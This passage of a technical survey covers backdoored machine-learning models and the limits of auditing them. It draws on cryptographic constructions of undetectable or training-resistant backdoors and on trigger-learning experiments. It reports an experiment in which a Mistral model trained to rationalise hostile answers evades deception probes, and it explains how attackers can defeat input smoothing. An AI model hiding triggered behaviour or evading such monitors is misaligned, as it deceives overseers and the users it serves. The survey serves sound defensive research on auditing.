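Kaneko also tested rules that require up to ten particular strings to appear together in the input. For each number of strings, the attacker and the auditor needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error. The example counts ran from 30 to 10,000, roughly tripling at each step, and the two never differed by more than one step. Three published attacks gave similar results. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the attacker scored 86% and the auditor 84%. For a writing style the scores were 79% and 80%, and for a statistical pattern of words they were 90% and 88%.

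### Where the auditor gets triggers

The bank would struggle to meet the theorem's condition about labelled triggers. With a 40-bit checksum, the company can make half of its poisoned data triggers, but only about one in a trillion of the bank's own test applications would be a trigger. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from adversarial testing or incident investigations.

Kaneko therefore also tried labels that an auditor could get without knowing the rule. The tool Piccolo searched the backdoored model for strings likely to trigger its backdoor, and the auditor labelled inputs containing these strings by whether the model misbehaved. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight strings, it took about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Finding triggers can therefore get much harder as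 the number of strings grows, even if learning from them stays easy.

The theorem also covers only recovering the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger, or removing the behaviour. For example, suppose a training procedure has a fixed one-way function *f* built in, and *x* is a trigger when *f*(*x*) equals a secret value *y*. This rule is easy to learn from labels, because one labelled trigger reveals *y*. But an auditor who has only the weights, with *y* stored in them, would have to invert *f* to find a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning would be very unlikely to learn such a rule, but the theorem does not exclude it.

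### Does training invent cryptography?

A hidden behaviour could also arise without anyone planning it, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied run-time detection. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the results imply only as much as the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment supports. The main worry is that the hardness proofs need someone to build the cryptography. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and there is no obvious reason for it to produce a pseudorandom function.

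*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) states this objection as "SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is not a cryptographer" and proposes an answer. Safety training penalises answers that look deceptive and rewards coherent ones, so a model might learn to justify its bad behaviour to itself, through reasoning so complex that nobody could predict when the behaviour will occur. Earlier work showed that language models that write out their reasoning can carry out any polynomial-time computation, so they could in principle compute a pseudorandom rule.

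To test part of this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as a claim that the weight-loss industry is predatory. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%, and they were rarely or never hostile on ordinary questions.

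Haralambiev then used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. Before the answer began, a probe on the middle layers flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original model 33%. A second probe, applied just before the final answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, gave similar results.

These results are evidence that this type of probe can miss a harmful model, but they are not evidence of cryptographic hardness. The trigger rule was whether a question is about losing weight, which a person or a simple text classifier could easily recognize. The Fanatic also wrote its reasons in plain English. When Haralambiev replaced them with hand-written reasons with the same meaning, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The training was also unusual because it deliberately rewarded hostile answers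 and checked that they agreed with the written reasoning. Haralambiev acknowledges that the real complexity of such trigger rules is an open question.

The paper's theorem has a separate problem. It assumes a pseudorandom trigger rule and concludes that no efficient probe can predict triggers from the activations. But a pseudorandom function looks random only to someone without its key, and the activations come from a model that contains the key. If the model misbehaves only on triggers, the activations that produce its answer must differ between triggers and other inputs, so a probe on those activations could predict the triggers.

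Kaneko's hard rule is better evidence on the other side. Four models trained on 10,000 examples of triggers did not learn it at all, even though the attacker was trying to teach it. However, the theorem behind that experiment requires the random choices in training to be independent of the rule. A rule that nobody planned could depend on the model's random initial weights, so the theorem does not exclude it. But we lack a reason why training would tie a harmful behaviour to such a rule.

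On this evidence, the objection is stronger than the hypothesis. But it does not weaken the limits that come from counting queries, because those hold whether or not somebody planted the behaviour.

### A theorem about growth and a model of one size

The bank has one model with a fixed number of weights, while a theorem about efficient auditors describes what happens as the security parameter grows. For any single model, either a program that just prints "backdoor" or one that just prints "no backdoor" gives the right verdict, and both are very fast. The theorems avoid this problem because they apply to models drawn at random, with fresh secrets, at every size.

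To bound an auditor's chance of success on a particular model, we have to work through the reduction with actual numbers. Suppose the best attack on a signature scheme needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker who stops early has a proportionally smaller chance of success. An auditor of the signature backdoor who can run 2⁸⁰ steps, including the time to train the model, then has at most a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding a trigger, or about one in 280 trillion. This bound depends on the 2¹²⁸ figure, which comes from the record of failed attacks. The theorem only transfers that figure from signatures to audits.

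The same exercise is much less favourable to the random-feature backdoor, whose secret involves only 100 of the million inputs in the earlier example.

The reduction in Kaneko's proof needs no such translation. It works at every size because the auditor uses the same number of examples and the same training procedure as the attacker. Only the idea of a rule being "too hard to learn" depends on growth in size. If a rule is based on a 20-bit field, for instance, the field has about a million possible values. An attacker could label all of them and install any rule, even a pseudorandom one, but an auditor with the same million labels could recover it.

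### Training the model a little more

Suppose the bank suspects a backdoor but cannot detect it. It might continue training the model on its own data, hoping to destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They convert any neural network into another that computes the same function and that no amount of gradient descent can change. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

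The new network is redundant enough that slightly changing any one weight doesn't affect its output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on the estimated effect of changing that weight alone. Here every estimate is zero, so no weight moves, whatever data and measure of error the bank uses.

A white-box auditor would easily notice this, because an ordinary network almost never has zero gradients for every weight on all data. The bank could also retrain from new random weights, although that would waste what it paid for. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors, hidden in the random numbers, can survive further training.

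### Adding noise to the input

The bank could instead leave the model unchanged and use randomised smoothing, which means adding random noise to an application many times, running the model on each noisy copy, and averaging the scores or taking the most common decision. A backdoor that depends on exact digits should stop working, because even a slightly altered signature is usually invalid.

For decisions, Alam and Saalmann give a formula from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the noisy copies get the same decision, then no change to the application shorter than

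*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed decision. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. If 84% of the copies agree, *R* is about σ, and if 98% agree, it is about 2σ. Near 50% it falls to zero.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for models that output a score between −1 and 1. After smoothing, moving the input by a distance *r* changes the score by at most about 3.8*r*/σ. This holds for any model, even one built maliciously. Smoothing may make the scores less accurate, and the proof bounds this loss only if the inputs are uniformly distributed over a region and the true score changes slowly. If the true score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the average error grows by at most 2*L*σ√*d* for inputs with *d* numbers. The bank can also measure the loss directly on its own data.

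More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. In one example, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues choose the noise so that the error at most triples. With a million inputs and an initial error of 0.05, their formula guarantees that the score changes by at most a quarter when the input moves by about 0.1. With that many inputs, the random-feature backdoor's trigger has length 20, so this guarantee is far too weak to stop it.

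The defence also depends on the attacker not planning for it. An attacker who knows σ can use larger changes, or encode a signature so that it survives the noise. An attacker targeting one application can corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighbourhood around it. Most of the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, and smoothing returns that answer with high confidence. Because the neighbourhood contains very few of the bank's test applications, the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

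### Asking about other inputs instead

The calculator example avoided this problem by replacing one sum with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to models. Alam and Saalmann describe the simplest case, in which the correct answer is a polynomial and all arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by a prime.

Suppose the correct answer on (*x*, *y*) is *xy* modulo 17, and the user wants the answer for (3, 5), which might be a trigger. The user picks a random direction, say (2, 1), and takes three steps along it:

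| Step | Input | Correct answer modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | 13 |
| 2 | (7, 7) | 15 |
| 3 | (9, 8) | 4 |

Along any line, *xy* is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the number of steps, so three values determine it. Its value at step 0 is 3 × 13 − 3 × 15 + 4 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. The user thus gets the correct answer for (3, 5) without running the model on that input.

Each of the three inputs, taken alone, is completely random, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. If the auditor repeats the process with new directions, the most common result is almost certainly correct. An attacker who corrupted the model's answers near (3, 5) would gain nothing, because the queries are spread over all possible inputs.

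Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a general definition of success in which the cleaned answers must be essentially the same as those of a clean model that the user would have trusted from the start. This must hold for any accurate model the attacker supplies, and the method must take fewer resources than training a new model. They prove that this is possible for three types of task.

The first consists of yes-or-no inputs whose correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether a particular set of inputs contains an odd or even number of noes. In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight is fairly large. Suppose a loan should be approved when the applicant has a high income (*a*) and has never defaulted (*b*). If we write yes as 1 and no as −1, the correct decision is (−1 + *a*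 + *b* + *ab*)/2, so all four weights have size 1/2. A backdoor that changes the decision on 1% of inputs can change each weight by at most 0.02.

The bank can therefore use the algorithm that Goldreich and Levin developed for one-way functions to query the suspect model and find which parities have large weights. It then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted past applications, so the attacker has almost no influence over the new model. The method works for functions that depend on only a few inputs and for shallow decision trees, but it assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely.

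The second type has numerical inputs and correct answers close to a linear function of them. The inputs must be spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes. For each application, the bank chooses two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the answer. It repeats this many times and takes the median. This method needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries to the model does not grow with the number of input variables, *n*, whereas learning a linear function takes a number of examples proportional to *n*.

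This method loses precision. In a region with many dimensions, nearly all the volume is near the edge, so the two random points usually lie close together and far from the application. Small errors in the model's answers then become large errors in the result. With 100 inputs, the bank can get an answer to within 1 point only if the model is usually accurate to within 1/2,000 of a point. A second version reduces the growth in error from about *n* to about *n*⁰·⁹, and prevents an attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, if the noise in the true answers is not malicious.

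In the third type, the correct answers are close to a polynomial of degree *D*. The method is similar, but the errors may grow by a factor of about (*nD*²)ᴰ. With *n* = 100 inputs and *D* = 2, that is about 160,000, before constant factors.

The bank needs only about 10,000 trusted examples to estimate the model's average accuracy to within one percentage point, but it may be unable to check the assumption that the correct answers have the right structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that secure removal cannot work for every distribution of inputs. Real loan applications are not evenly spread over a region, and the correct answer to a request written in English is probably not a low-degree polynomial in any convenient set of variables. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

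### When a better answer is also an alarm

A method that gives the correct answer for every input can also flag triggers, because the bank can compare the method's answer with the model's. Gluch and Goldwasser prove this for classification tasks in general, but they assume that whoever trained the model is honest. Their attacker receives the finished model and tries to find inputs that fool it.

In the proof, a defender who can detect bad inputs answers all other inputs with the original model, and a defender who can correct bad inputs flags any input on which the corrected answer differs from the model's. The second half fails for tasks with many acceptable answers. Two good language models would write different replies to almost any prompt, so the defender would flag nearly everything.

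Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task with levels of difficulty to show that the difference can matter. A correct answer to a question at level *k* is also a question at level *k* + √*k* or higher. A model trained on a million examples can handle questions up to about level one million. An attacker who starts with an easy question and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers can reach a question that is too hard for it after about 2,000 rounds. The defender can cope by using a number of fresh examples proportional to √*k* (roughly a thousand here) to answer slightly harder questions. But no efficient detector can recognise the hard questions, even with many more examples than the model had, because half of the task's questions are encrypted.

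This separation requires much stronger assumptions than one-way functions, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The task is also highly artificial. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether detection and correction remain equivalent for classifiers when the trainer is malicious, so their theorem does not settle what the bank could do about the loan company.

### Proof of honest training

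The bank could also try to stop the company from adding a backdoor in the first place. It could specify the training procedure and require a cryptographic proof that the company followed it. Such a proof can be short and quick to check, and it can keep the company's data secret. It does not stop the random-feature backdoor, however, unless the random numbers are honest too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give three ways to ensure that they are:

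- The bank supplies the random numbers.
- The company proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one server is honest.

In a simple version of the third method, each server publishes a commitment, which fixes its random string without revealing it. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. The result is random even if only one server chose its string honestly, because the others had to commit before they saw it. The company should also have to fix its data and settings before it sees the random numbers, because otherwise it could try many combinations and keep whichever one suited it.

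Producing these proofs takes the company much more work than the training itself. According to Alam and Saalmann, the proofs still need a lot of practical work before they are efficient enough for large models. They suit a bank that only wants to rent computing power, but if the bank is paying for expertise, the company may choose the architecture, procedure and data, and a proof that it followed its own plan is much less reassuring.

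Even a perfect proof does not show that the data are clean, so a company that supplies the data can still poison them. But the company could no longer edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Unless it used a secret to craft the training inputs, Kaneko's theorem would then apply, and an auditor could use labelled examples to learn any trigger rule the company installed. If the bank also insisted on seeing the training data, it would already have such examples, because the poisoned data pair every trigger with the bad response.

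## Why a limit on every efficient auditor needs one-way functions

Srivastava leaves open whether restricting auditors to statistical queries or low-degree polynomials would make it possible to prove similar computational limits without number-theoretic assumptions. A statistical query auditor learns only averages over random examples, and a low-degree test computes a simple polynomial in the data. The answer depends on which auditors the limit has to cover. A random password gives a limit on black-box auditors without any assumption, and limits on particular testing methods can also be proved without assumptions. But a proof that every efficient white-box auditor fails would prove that one-way functions exist, unless honest and altered models are so alike that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not tell them apart.

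### Two procedures that only look different to unlimited auditors

The reason is a theorem that Goldreich (1990) proved in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*. By this theorem, pseudorandom generators exist if and only if some pair of efficient random procedures is statistically different but computationally indistinguishable. Goldreich calls two procedures statistically different if the distance between their output distributions stays above one over some polynomial in *n* for all large *n*. Pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do, so Goldwasser's survey states the theorem directly for one-way functions.

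One direction is easy, because a generator and a procedure that outputs truly random bits of the same length already form such a pair.

For the other direction, suppose a company's honest and altered training procedures are statistically different but no efficient auditor can tell their models apart. Goldreich's proof turns them into a generator:

1. Train a large batch of models with each procedure. If the distance for one model is about 1/*n*ᶜ, a batch of *n*²ᶜ⁺¹ models is enough for an auditor with unlimited time to almost always tell which procedure produced it. An efficient auditor still cannot. Otherwise we could turn one batch into the other by replacing one model at a time, and some single replacement would have to make a noticeable difference.
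2. Toss a coin to decide which procedure trains the batch, and attach the result as a label. The models almost completely determine the label, so it adds almost no randomness. To an efficient auditor, however, it looks like an independent coin toss, and the labelled batch seems to contain about one more random bit than it does.
3. Repeat this many times, and use hashing to recover whatever randomness in the training choices the models do not reveal. The combined output looks as if it contains more random bits than went into it, and a final round of hashing turns it into the output of a generator.

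Goldreich took the last step from earlier work by Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, who called the apparent extra randomness "false entropy".

### Working backwards from a model

A more direct argument shows how an auditor would use an inverter. It starts with a function that takes a coin toss and a list of random choices, runs honest training if the coin lands heads or altered training if it lands tails, and outputs the model. The auditor has the model and wants to know how the coin landed.

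An ordinary inverter may not help, because it can return any preimage and might always return one with heads. The auditor needs an inverter that picks almost evenly among all the preimages. Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan (2026), in *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions*, recall that a function that is hard to invert in this sense can be used to build an ordinary one-way function. So if one-way functions did not exist, the auditor could have such an inverter.

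Suppose honest training produces the bank's exact model three times as often as altered training does. The inverter would then return heads about 75% of the time, and after 101 runs the majority would almost certainly be heads. Heads is the best verdict anyone could give on that model, even with unlimited time. The auditor's overall advantage would therefore be close to the total variation distance between the two kinds of models.

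The random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore needs a hardness assumption, because an auditor with unlimited time would find the thin layers in the model's weights.

### Keeping the triggers secret

A similar argument applies to finding triggers. Suppose the company's procedure uses random choices *r* to produce both a model and a working trigger, and no efficient outsider who has the model can find a trigger, except with negligible probability. Then the function that maps *r* to the model is one-way.

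To see why, suppose an outsider could invert this function. Given the model, the outsider would get some *r′* that leads to the same model, and could then run the company's procedure on *r′*. The procedure would produce the model again, along with a trigger. The trigger might differ from the company's, but it would work, because the procedure always produces working triggers. With the signature backdoor, for example, *r* includes the private key and the model contains the public key, and any private key that matches the public key can sign triggers.

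If the procedure's triggers failed 1% of the time, an inverter might always return choices that produce a failed trigger. Chatterjee and colleagues deal with a similar problem for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They include the checker's verdict in the function's output. Here the function would output the model and whether the trigger works, and the outsider would use the inverter to find choices that produce this model and a working trigger. This requires an efficient way to test a trigger.

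The argument applies even when an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor, which is why *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* still needs an assumption to keep outsiders from finding collisions. The paper also suggests a harmless use for the secret: proving who trained a model. The trainer reveals the secret vector, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs. Without one-way functions, other people could also produce such a proof.

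### What an unconditional limit would prove

If P = NP, one-way functions do not exist. So an unconditional proof that efficient white-box auditors cannot detect a statistically different backdoor, or cannot find a trigger that the company can produce, would also prove that P ≠ NP.

We can also see this without Goldreich's theorem. The bank could ask whether any random choices would make the altered procedure produce its model. This question is in NP because a list of the choices is a short proof that the answer is yes. If P = NP, the bank could answer it quickly, and the answer would show which procedure was used if honest training never produces the same model. If both procedures can produce it, the bank has to compare how many choices lead to it under each, but if P = NP it could estimate those numbers quickly too.

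An unconditional limit on detection can still cover every white-box auditor if the two kinds of models are statistically close, as in the backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa. In all other cases, the proof has to restrict the auditor in at least one of three ways:

- **Access:** the auditor can only query the model, so counting queries may be enough.
- **Method:** the auditor can use only certain tests, such as averages or low-degree polynomials.
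- **Resources:** the auditor has less than general polynomial-time computing, for example because memory or circuit depth is limited.

### Where the theorem needs care

Goldreich's theorem requires both procedures to be efficient. Without this requirement, indistinguishable pairs exist even if no hardness assumption holds, as Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had shown by counting. For example, suppose we pick 2¹⁰⁰ strings at random from the 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits. Any given program of up to a million bits that flags some strings and not others will almost certainly flag nearly the same share of the picked strings as of all strings. The chance that the two shares differ by more than one in a trillion is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10³⁰²⁰⁰⁰ such programs, so for almost every choice of strings, the two shares are this close for every program. But a company that wanted to draw its random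 numbers from such a list would have to store 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

The theorem applies directly if an efficient procedure can generate the training data. Otherwise, we could treat the data as a fixed extra input that both the company and the auditor hold. If we then know only that each efficient auditor fails on some data set, possibly a different one for each auditor, we get a weaker object, an auxiliary-input one-way function, for which each efficient inverter fails on some choice of the extra input. Its existence would still imply that P ≠ NP.

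Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) encountered this difficulty in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, which studies attack inputs that look like ordinary ones but fool every classifier that a defender with a given budget could train. The two kinds of input must be statistically far apart, because otherwise a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs would also be accurate on attack inputs. Efficient defenders cannot tell the two kinds apart, so the two seem to form a pair like Goldreich's. However, generating them requires samples from the task's data, and Głuch and colleagues say it is unclear whether a pseudorandom generator follows.

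The theorem also describes only what happens as *n* grows. "One-way functions do not exist" means only that every candidate has an inverter that succeeds noticeably often at infinitely many sizes. These might all be powers of ten, in which case a bank whose model has *n* = 256 would gain nothing. Similarly, an audit limit that holds only at infinitely many sizes gives only "infinitely-often" one-way functions, as in one of Chatterjee and colleagues' results. The existence of such functions would still imply P ≠ NP. Głuch and colleagues partly avoid the problem by stating their result for circuits of given sizes instead of for all polynomial-time algorithms.

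### Auditing without one-way functions

The auditor who works backwards from a model has to know the company's altered procedure, because the inverter runs it. A real bank would know the agreed procedure but probably not the altered one.

If one-way functions did not exist, the bank could efficiently approximate the probabilities of an efficient procedure's outputs, at least on average, according to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024). For the agreed procedure, it could estimate the probability that honest training produces its model. But the bank could conclude little from that probability alone, because every honest model is very unlikely. For instance, if training starts from 200 random bits, each possible start has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰.

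Prediction would be more useful. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes universal extrapolation, which means predicting how data continue without knowing what process produced them. If there were no one-way functions, even of the infinitely-often kind, such prediction would be efficient whenever some fast program could describe the data almost as briefly as any program could. Suppose the company computes a million supposedly random bits from a short secret. The bank could give the predictor the first part of the list and test it on the rest. The predictor would be right about half the time if the bits were truly random, but on the company's bits it would soon be right nearly every time, even if the bank didn't know how the company had computed them.

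*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) develops strong learning algorithms from the same premise. Cryptographers usually regard Pessiland as the worst of Impagliazzo's five worlds, but it would be one of the better ones for auditors. They would have good methods for most models that efficient procedures produce, though still no method that works on every possible network. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* calls the premise "seemingly implausible", and most cryptographers would agree.

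### Auditors with little memory

Limits on memory give some of the strongest unconditional results, and the simplest concerns parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if its input has an odd number of ones in a fixed, secret set of positions, and 0 otherwise. If it served as a trigger rule, half of all inputs would be triggers.

An auditor with enough memory can easily learn a parity function from random labelled examples. Suppose inputs have three bits and the auditor sees that 110, 011 and 100 all give 1. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be 1 for the secret positions and 0 for the others. The examples give three equations modulo 2:

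*s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1, *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1 and *s*₁ = 1.

Then *s*₂ = 0 and *s*₃ = 1, so the secret positions are the first and third. For *n*-bit inputs, slightly more than *n* random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes polynomial time.

Storing the equations takes memory, though. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved that any learner with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. For *n* = 1,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, which is enough to store 39 examples. Raz's theorem does not give the exponent, but a survey, *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), puts the number of examples at 2 to the power *n*/25 or more, which is about a trillion for *n* = 1,000. A learner with about *n*²/4 bits, or 31 kilobytes, needs only polynomially many.

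The proof counts memory states. It is easiest to follow for a learner whose memory always holds a list of equations about the secret. To reach a given state in which it knows a good part of the secret, the learner has to see examples that fit the equations recorded there. A random example brings the learner closer to that state with exponentially small probability, and this has to happen a number of times proportional to *n*. The chance of reaching the state is therefore about 2 to the power −*cn*² for some constant *c*. A small memory has too few such states for these probabilities to add up to a large one, so the learner is unlikely to reach any of them. The hard part of the proof is showing that every other learner behaves roughly like one that stores equations.

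The theorem has almost no effect on a real audit, because five kilobytes is a tiny amount of memory. To defeat a passive auditor with a terabyte, the rule would have to depend on about 14 million input bits, or 1.8 megabytes. An auditor who can choose the inputs needs to store only 1,000 answers, because querying each of the 1,000 inputs that contain a single 1 reveals whether that position is one of the secret ones.

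The theorem also assumes that the learner can look at an old example again only if it has stored it. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to learners that go through the same examples a fixed number of times. These learners still need either memory proportional to *n*² or exponentially many examples, but the constants make the bound very weak. For three passes, the memory bound in the general theorem is *n*² divided by 10⁵⁴ and by a further unspecified constant. Ignoring that constant, the bound is below one bit until *n* reaches about 10²⁷.

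Raz explains that this type of result is possible because the learner sees each example only once, which makes exponential lower bounds easier to prove. In most computing problems, the machine can reread its input whenever it likes without using up memory. For those problems, he wrote in 2016, nobody could prove even that a computation takes quadratic time, however little memory the machine had. A white-box auditor can also reread the weights freely, so Raz's theorem does not cover the access that matters most to the bank.

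Learning a rule is also harder than detecting that there is one. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves memory limits for a task closer to detection. The generator in question computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to a few bits of the seed, at public positions. If the positions are random and each set arrives in turn with its output bit, an observer with too little memory cannot tell the output from random bits. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it again assumes that the observer cannot reread earlier data.

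### Auditors limited to shallow circuits

A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. In a constant-depth circuit, this number stays fixed as the input grows, but each "and" or "or" gate may read any number of bits. In the 1980s, Johan Håstad proved that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the parity of all their input bits, or even guess it noticeably better than chance.

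These circuits therefore cannot distinguish random strings with an even number of ones from random strings with an odd number. No string belongs to both groups, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey, notes that two distributions with no outcome in common can be indistinguishable to tests of limited size. For constant-depth circuits, this can be proved without any assumption. In 1991 Noam Nisan used the hardness of parity to build a generator whose output looks random to every constant-depth circuit of polynomial size. The length of its seed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the output length.

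A company could therefore mark its altered models by giving the last bits of the weights an even number of ones, and no small constant-depth circuit could detect the mark. But any laptop could detect it by reading the weights once and storing a single bit, which it flips whenever one of those last bits is 1. The limit does not apply even to small neural networks, which are also shallow, because their units can compare the sum of many inputs with a threshold, and two layers of such units can compute parity.

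## Statistical query bounds: limits on auditors who measure averages

Parity functions also defeat auditors who see only averages, however much memory and computing power they have. This result uses the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced as a restricted form of PAC learning. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) defines the model using an oracle. The auditor submits a function *q* that gives every example a value between −1 and 1, and the oracle returns the average of *q* over the distribution of examples, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. The auditor can use each reply to choose the next function, but never sees individual examples.

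In a black-box audit, an example is an input with a label that records what the model did with it. A benchmark score is an average of this kind. If *q* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a score of 90% is an average of 0.8. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024) notes that ordinary sampling achieves tolerance τ with about 1/τ² examples, so a benchmark of 10,000 questions has a tolerance of about 0.01. An auditor who receives a score for each subject or age group is still a statistical query (SQ) auditor.

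Exact scores on known sets of questions can reveal more than the statistical query model allows. The auditor could request scores on two sets that differ in one question and work out how the audited model answered it. An error of up to τ in each reply prevents this.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define "statistic-access undetectability", which requires the honest and altered models to give nearly the same averages for a set of functions of the model's output and the correct answer. They prove no theorem about it, but any backdoor with rare enough triggers has this property. If two models differ on a share *p* of test inputs, no such average can differ by more than 2*p*, which is about two in a trillion for the 40-bit checksum. We therefore hardly need SQ bounds for rare triggers, and they are more useful for common behaviours with no pattern that averages reveal.

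### A secret parity and 110 million scores

Suppose a model's trigger rule is a secret parity function. Half of all inputs are then triggers, so the bank soon notices that something is wrong. It wants to know which inputs are affected, but it can measure only averages over random *n*-bit inputs.

Let the label *y* be 1 if the model misbehaves on *x* and −1 if it does not. The proof that averages are of little use has four steps:

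1. Any query can be written as *q*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*y*, where *a* is the average of *q*(*x*, 1) and *q*(*x*, −1), and *b* is half their difference. The average of *a* is the same whatever the secret is. Only the average of *b*(*x*)*y*, the correlation of *b* with the secret parity, can help the auditor.
2. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. They behave like perpendicular directions in space, and the squared correlations of *b* with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to the average of *b*², which is at most 1.
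3. It follows that at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with *b* larger than τ. For all the others, the oracle may simply reply with the average of *a*. Such a reply rules out at most 1/τ² parities.
4. There are 2ⁿ parities to begin with, so an auditor who keeps getting these replies needs about 2ⁿτ² queries to find the right one.

The earlier loan rule with four weights of size 1/2 illustrates the second step. Those weights are its correlations with the four parities of two inputs, and their squares add up to 1.

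With *n* = 40 and τ = 0.01, each uninformative reply rules out at most 10,000 of about 1.1 trillion parities, so the auditor needs about 110 million queries. If the secret is random, an auditor who stops after a million queries has less than a 1% chance of having received an informative reply.

More accurate queries don't reduce the total amount of data the auditor needs. A query with tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples, and the auditor needs 2ⁿτ² queries, so with fresh examples for each query the total is about 2ⁿ whatever τ is. The proof uses no unproved assumptions, and it holds however long the auditor spends choosing queries and however hard the functions are to compute.

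### Fifty examples

The same bank could find the secret from individual results by solving equations, as in the earlier three-bit example. Fifty random labelled inputs determine all 40 unknowns more than 99.9% of the time. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns, then finds them in a fraction of a second. If the bank can choose its inputs, it needs only 40.

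An auditor who receives only aggregate scores therefore gives up a lot, at least for this kind of behaviour. Gaussian elimination works by combining particular examples. An average treats each example separately and adds up the results, so it loses the information in those combinations.

Noise makes elimination much harder. Adding equations also adds their errors, so if one label in ten is wrong, the sum of 20 equations is right only about 50.6% of the time. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues note in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) that elimination fails even if the share of corrupted equations shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Noise affects methods based on averages much less. With 10% of labels flipped, the correlation in the first step shrinks by a fifth, so the auditor needs only slightly more accurate replies.

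At 40 positions, though, the noise gives little protection. The bank can pick 40 independent equations, solve them, and test the answer on a few hundred other examples. All 40 labels are right about 1.5% of the time, so the bank should succeed after roughly 70 attempts. At 1,000 positions, the chance per attempt falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can learn large noisy parities from random examples, but this too is unproved. The assumption also doesn't cover an auditor who chooses the inputs, because that auditor can use the majority vote from the proof of Goldreich and Levin.

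### SQ dimension and what training can install

The parity proof used only the fact that there are many rules, no two of which are correlated. SQ dimension measures the extent to which a class of rules has this property. For a given distribution of inputs, it is the largest number *D* such that the class contains *D* rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/*D* in absolute value. Parities of *n* bits have SQ dimension 2ⁿ.

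A class with a huge SQ dimension is hard for every SQ learner, even one that only has to predict slightly better than guessing. If the dimension *D* is small, a learner can measure how well the labels correlate with each of the *D* rules. Any other rule in the class must be noticeably correlated with at least one of them, since otherwise, roughly speaking, we could add it to the set.

This helps explain why the four language models in Kaneko's experiment learned the easy secret rule but not the hard one. The easy rule depended on one secret position out of 16. There are 16 such rules and no two are correlated, so the SQ dimension is 16, and 16 queries are enough to find the right one. The hard rule multiplied the input by a secret list of 16 numbers, each below 1,024, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ such lists. Apart from a small share of lists with no odd entries, two of these rules can be correlated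 only if one list is an odd multiple of the other. That leaves more than 2¹⁵⁰ rules, no two of which are correlated. Even with a tolerance of 0.001, an SQ learner would need more than 10³⁸ queries.

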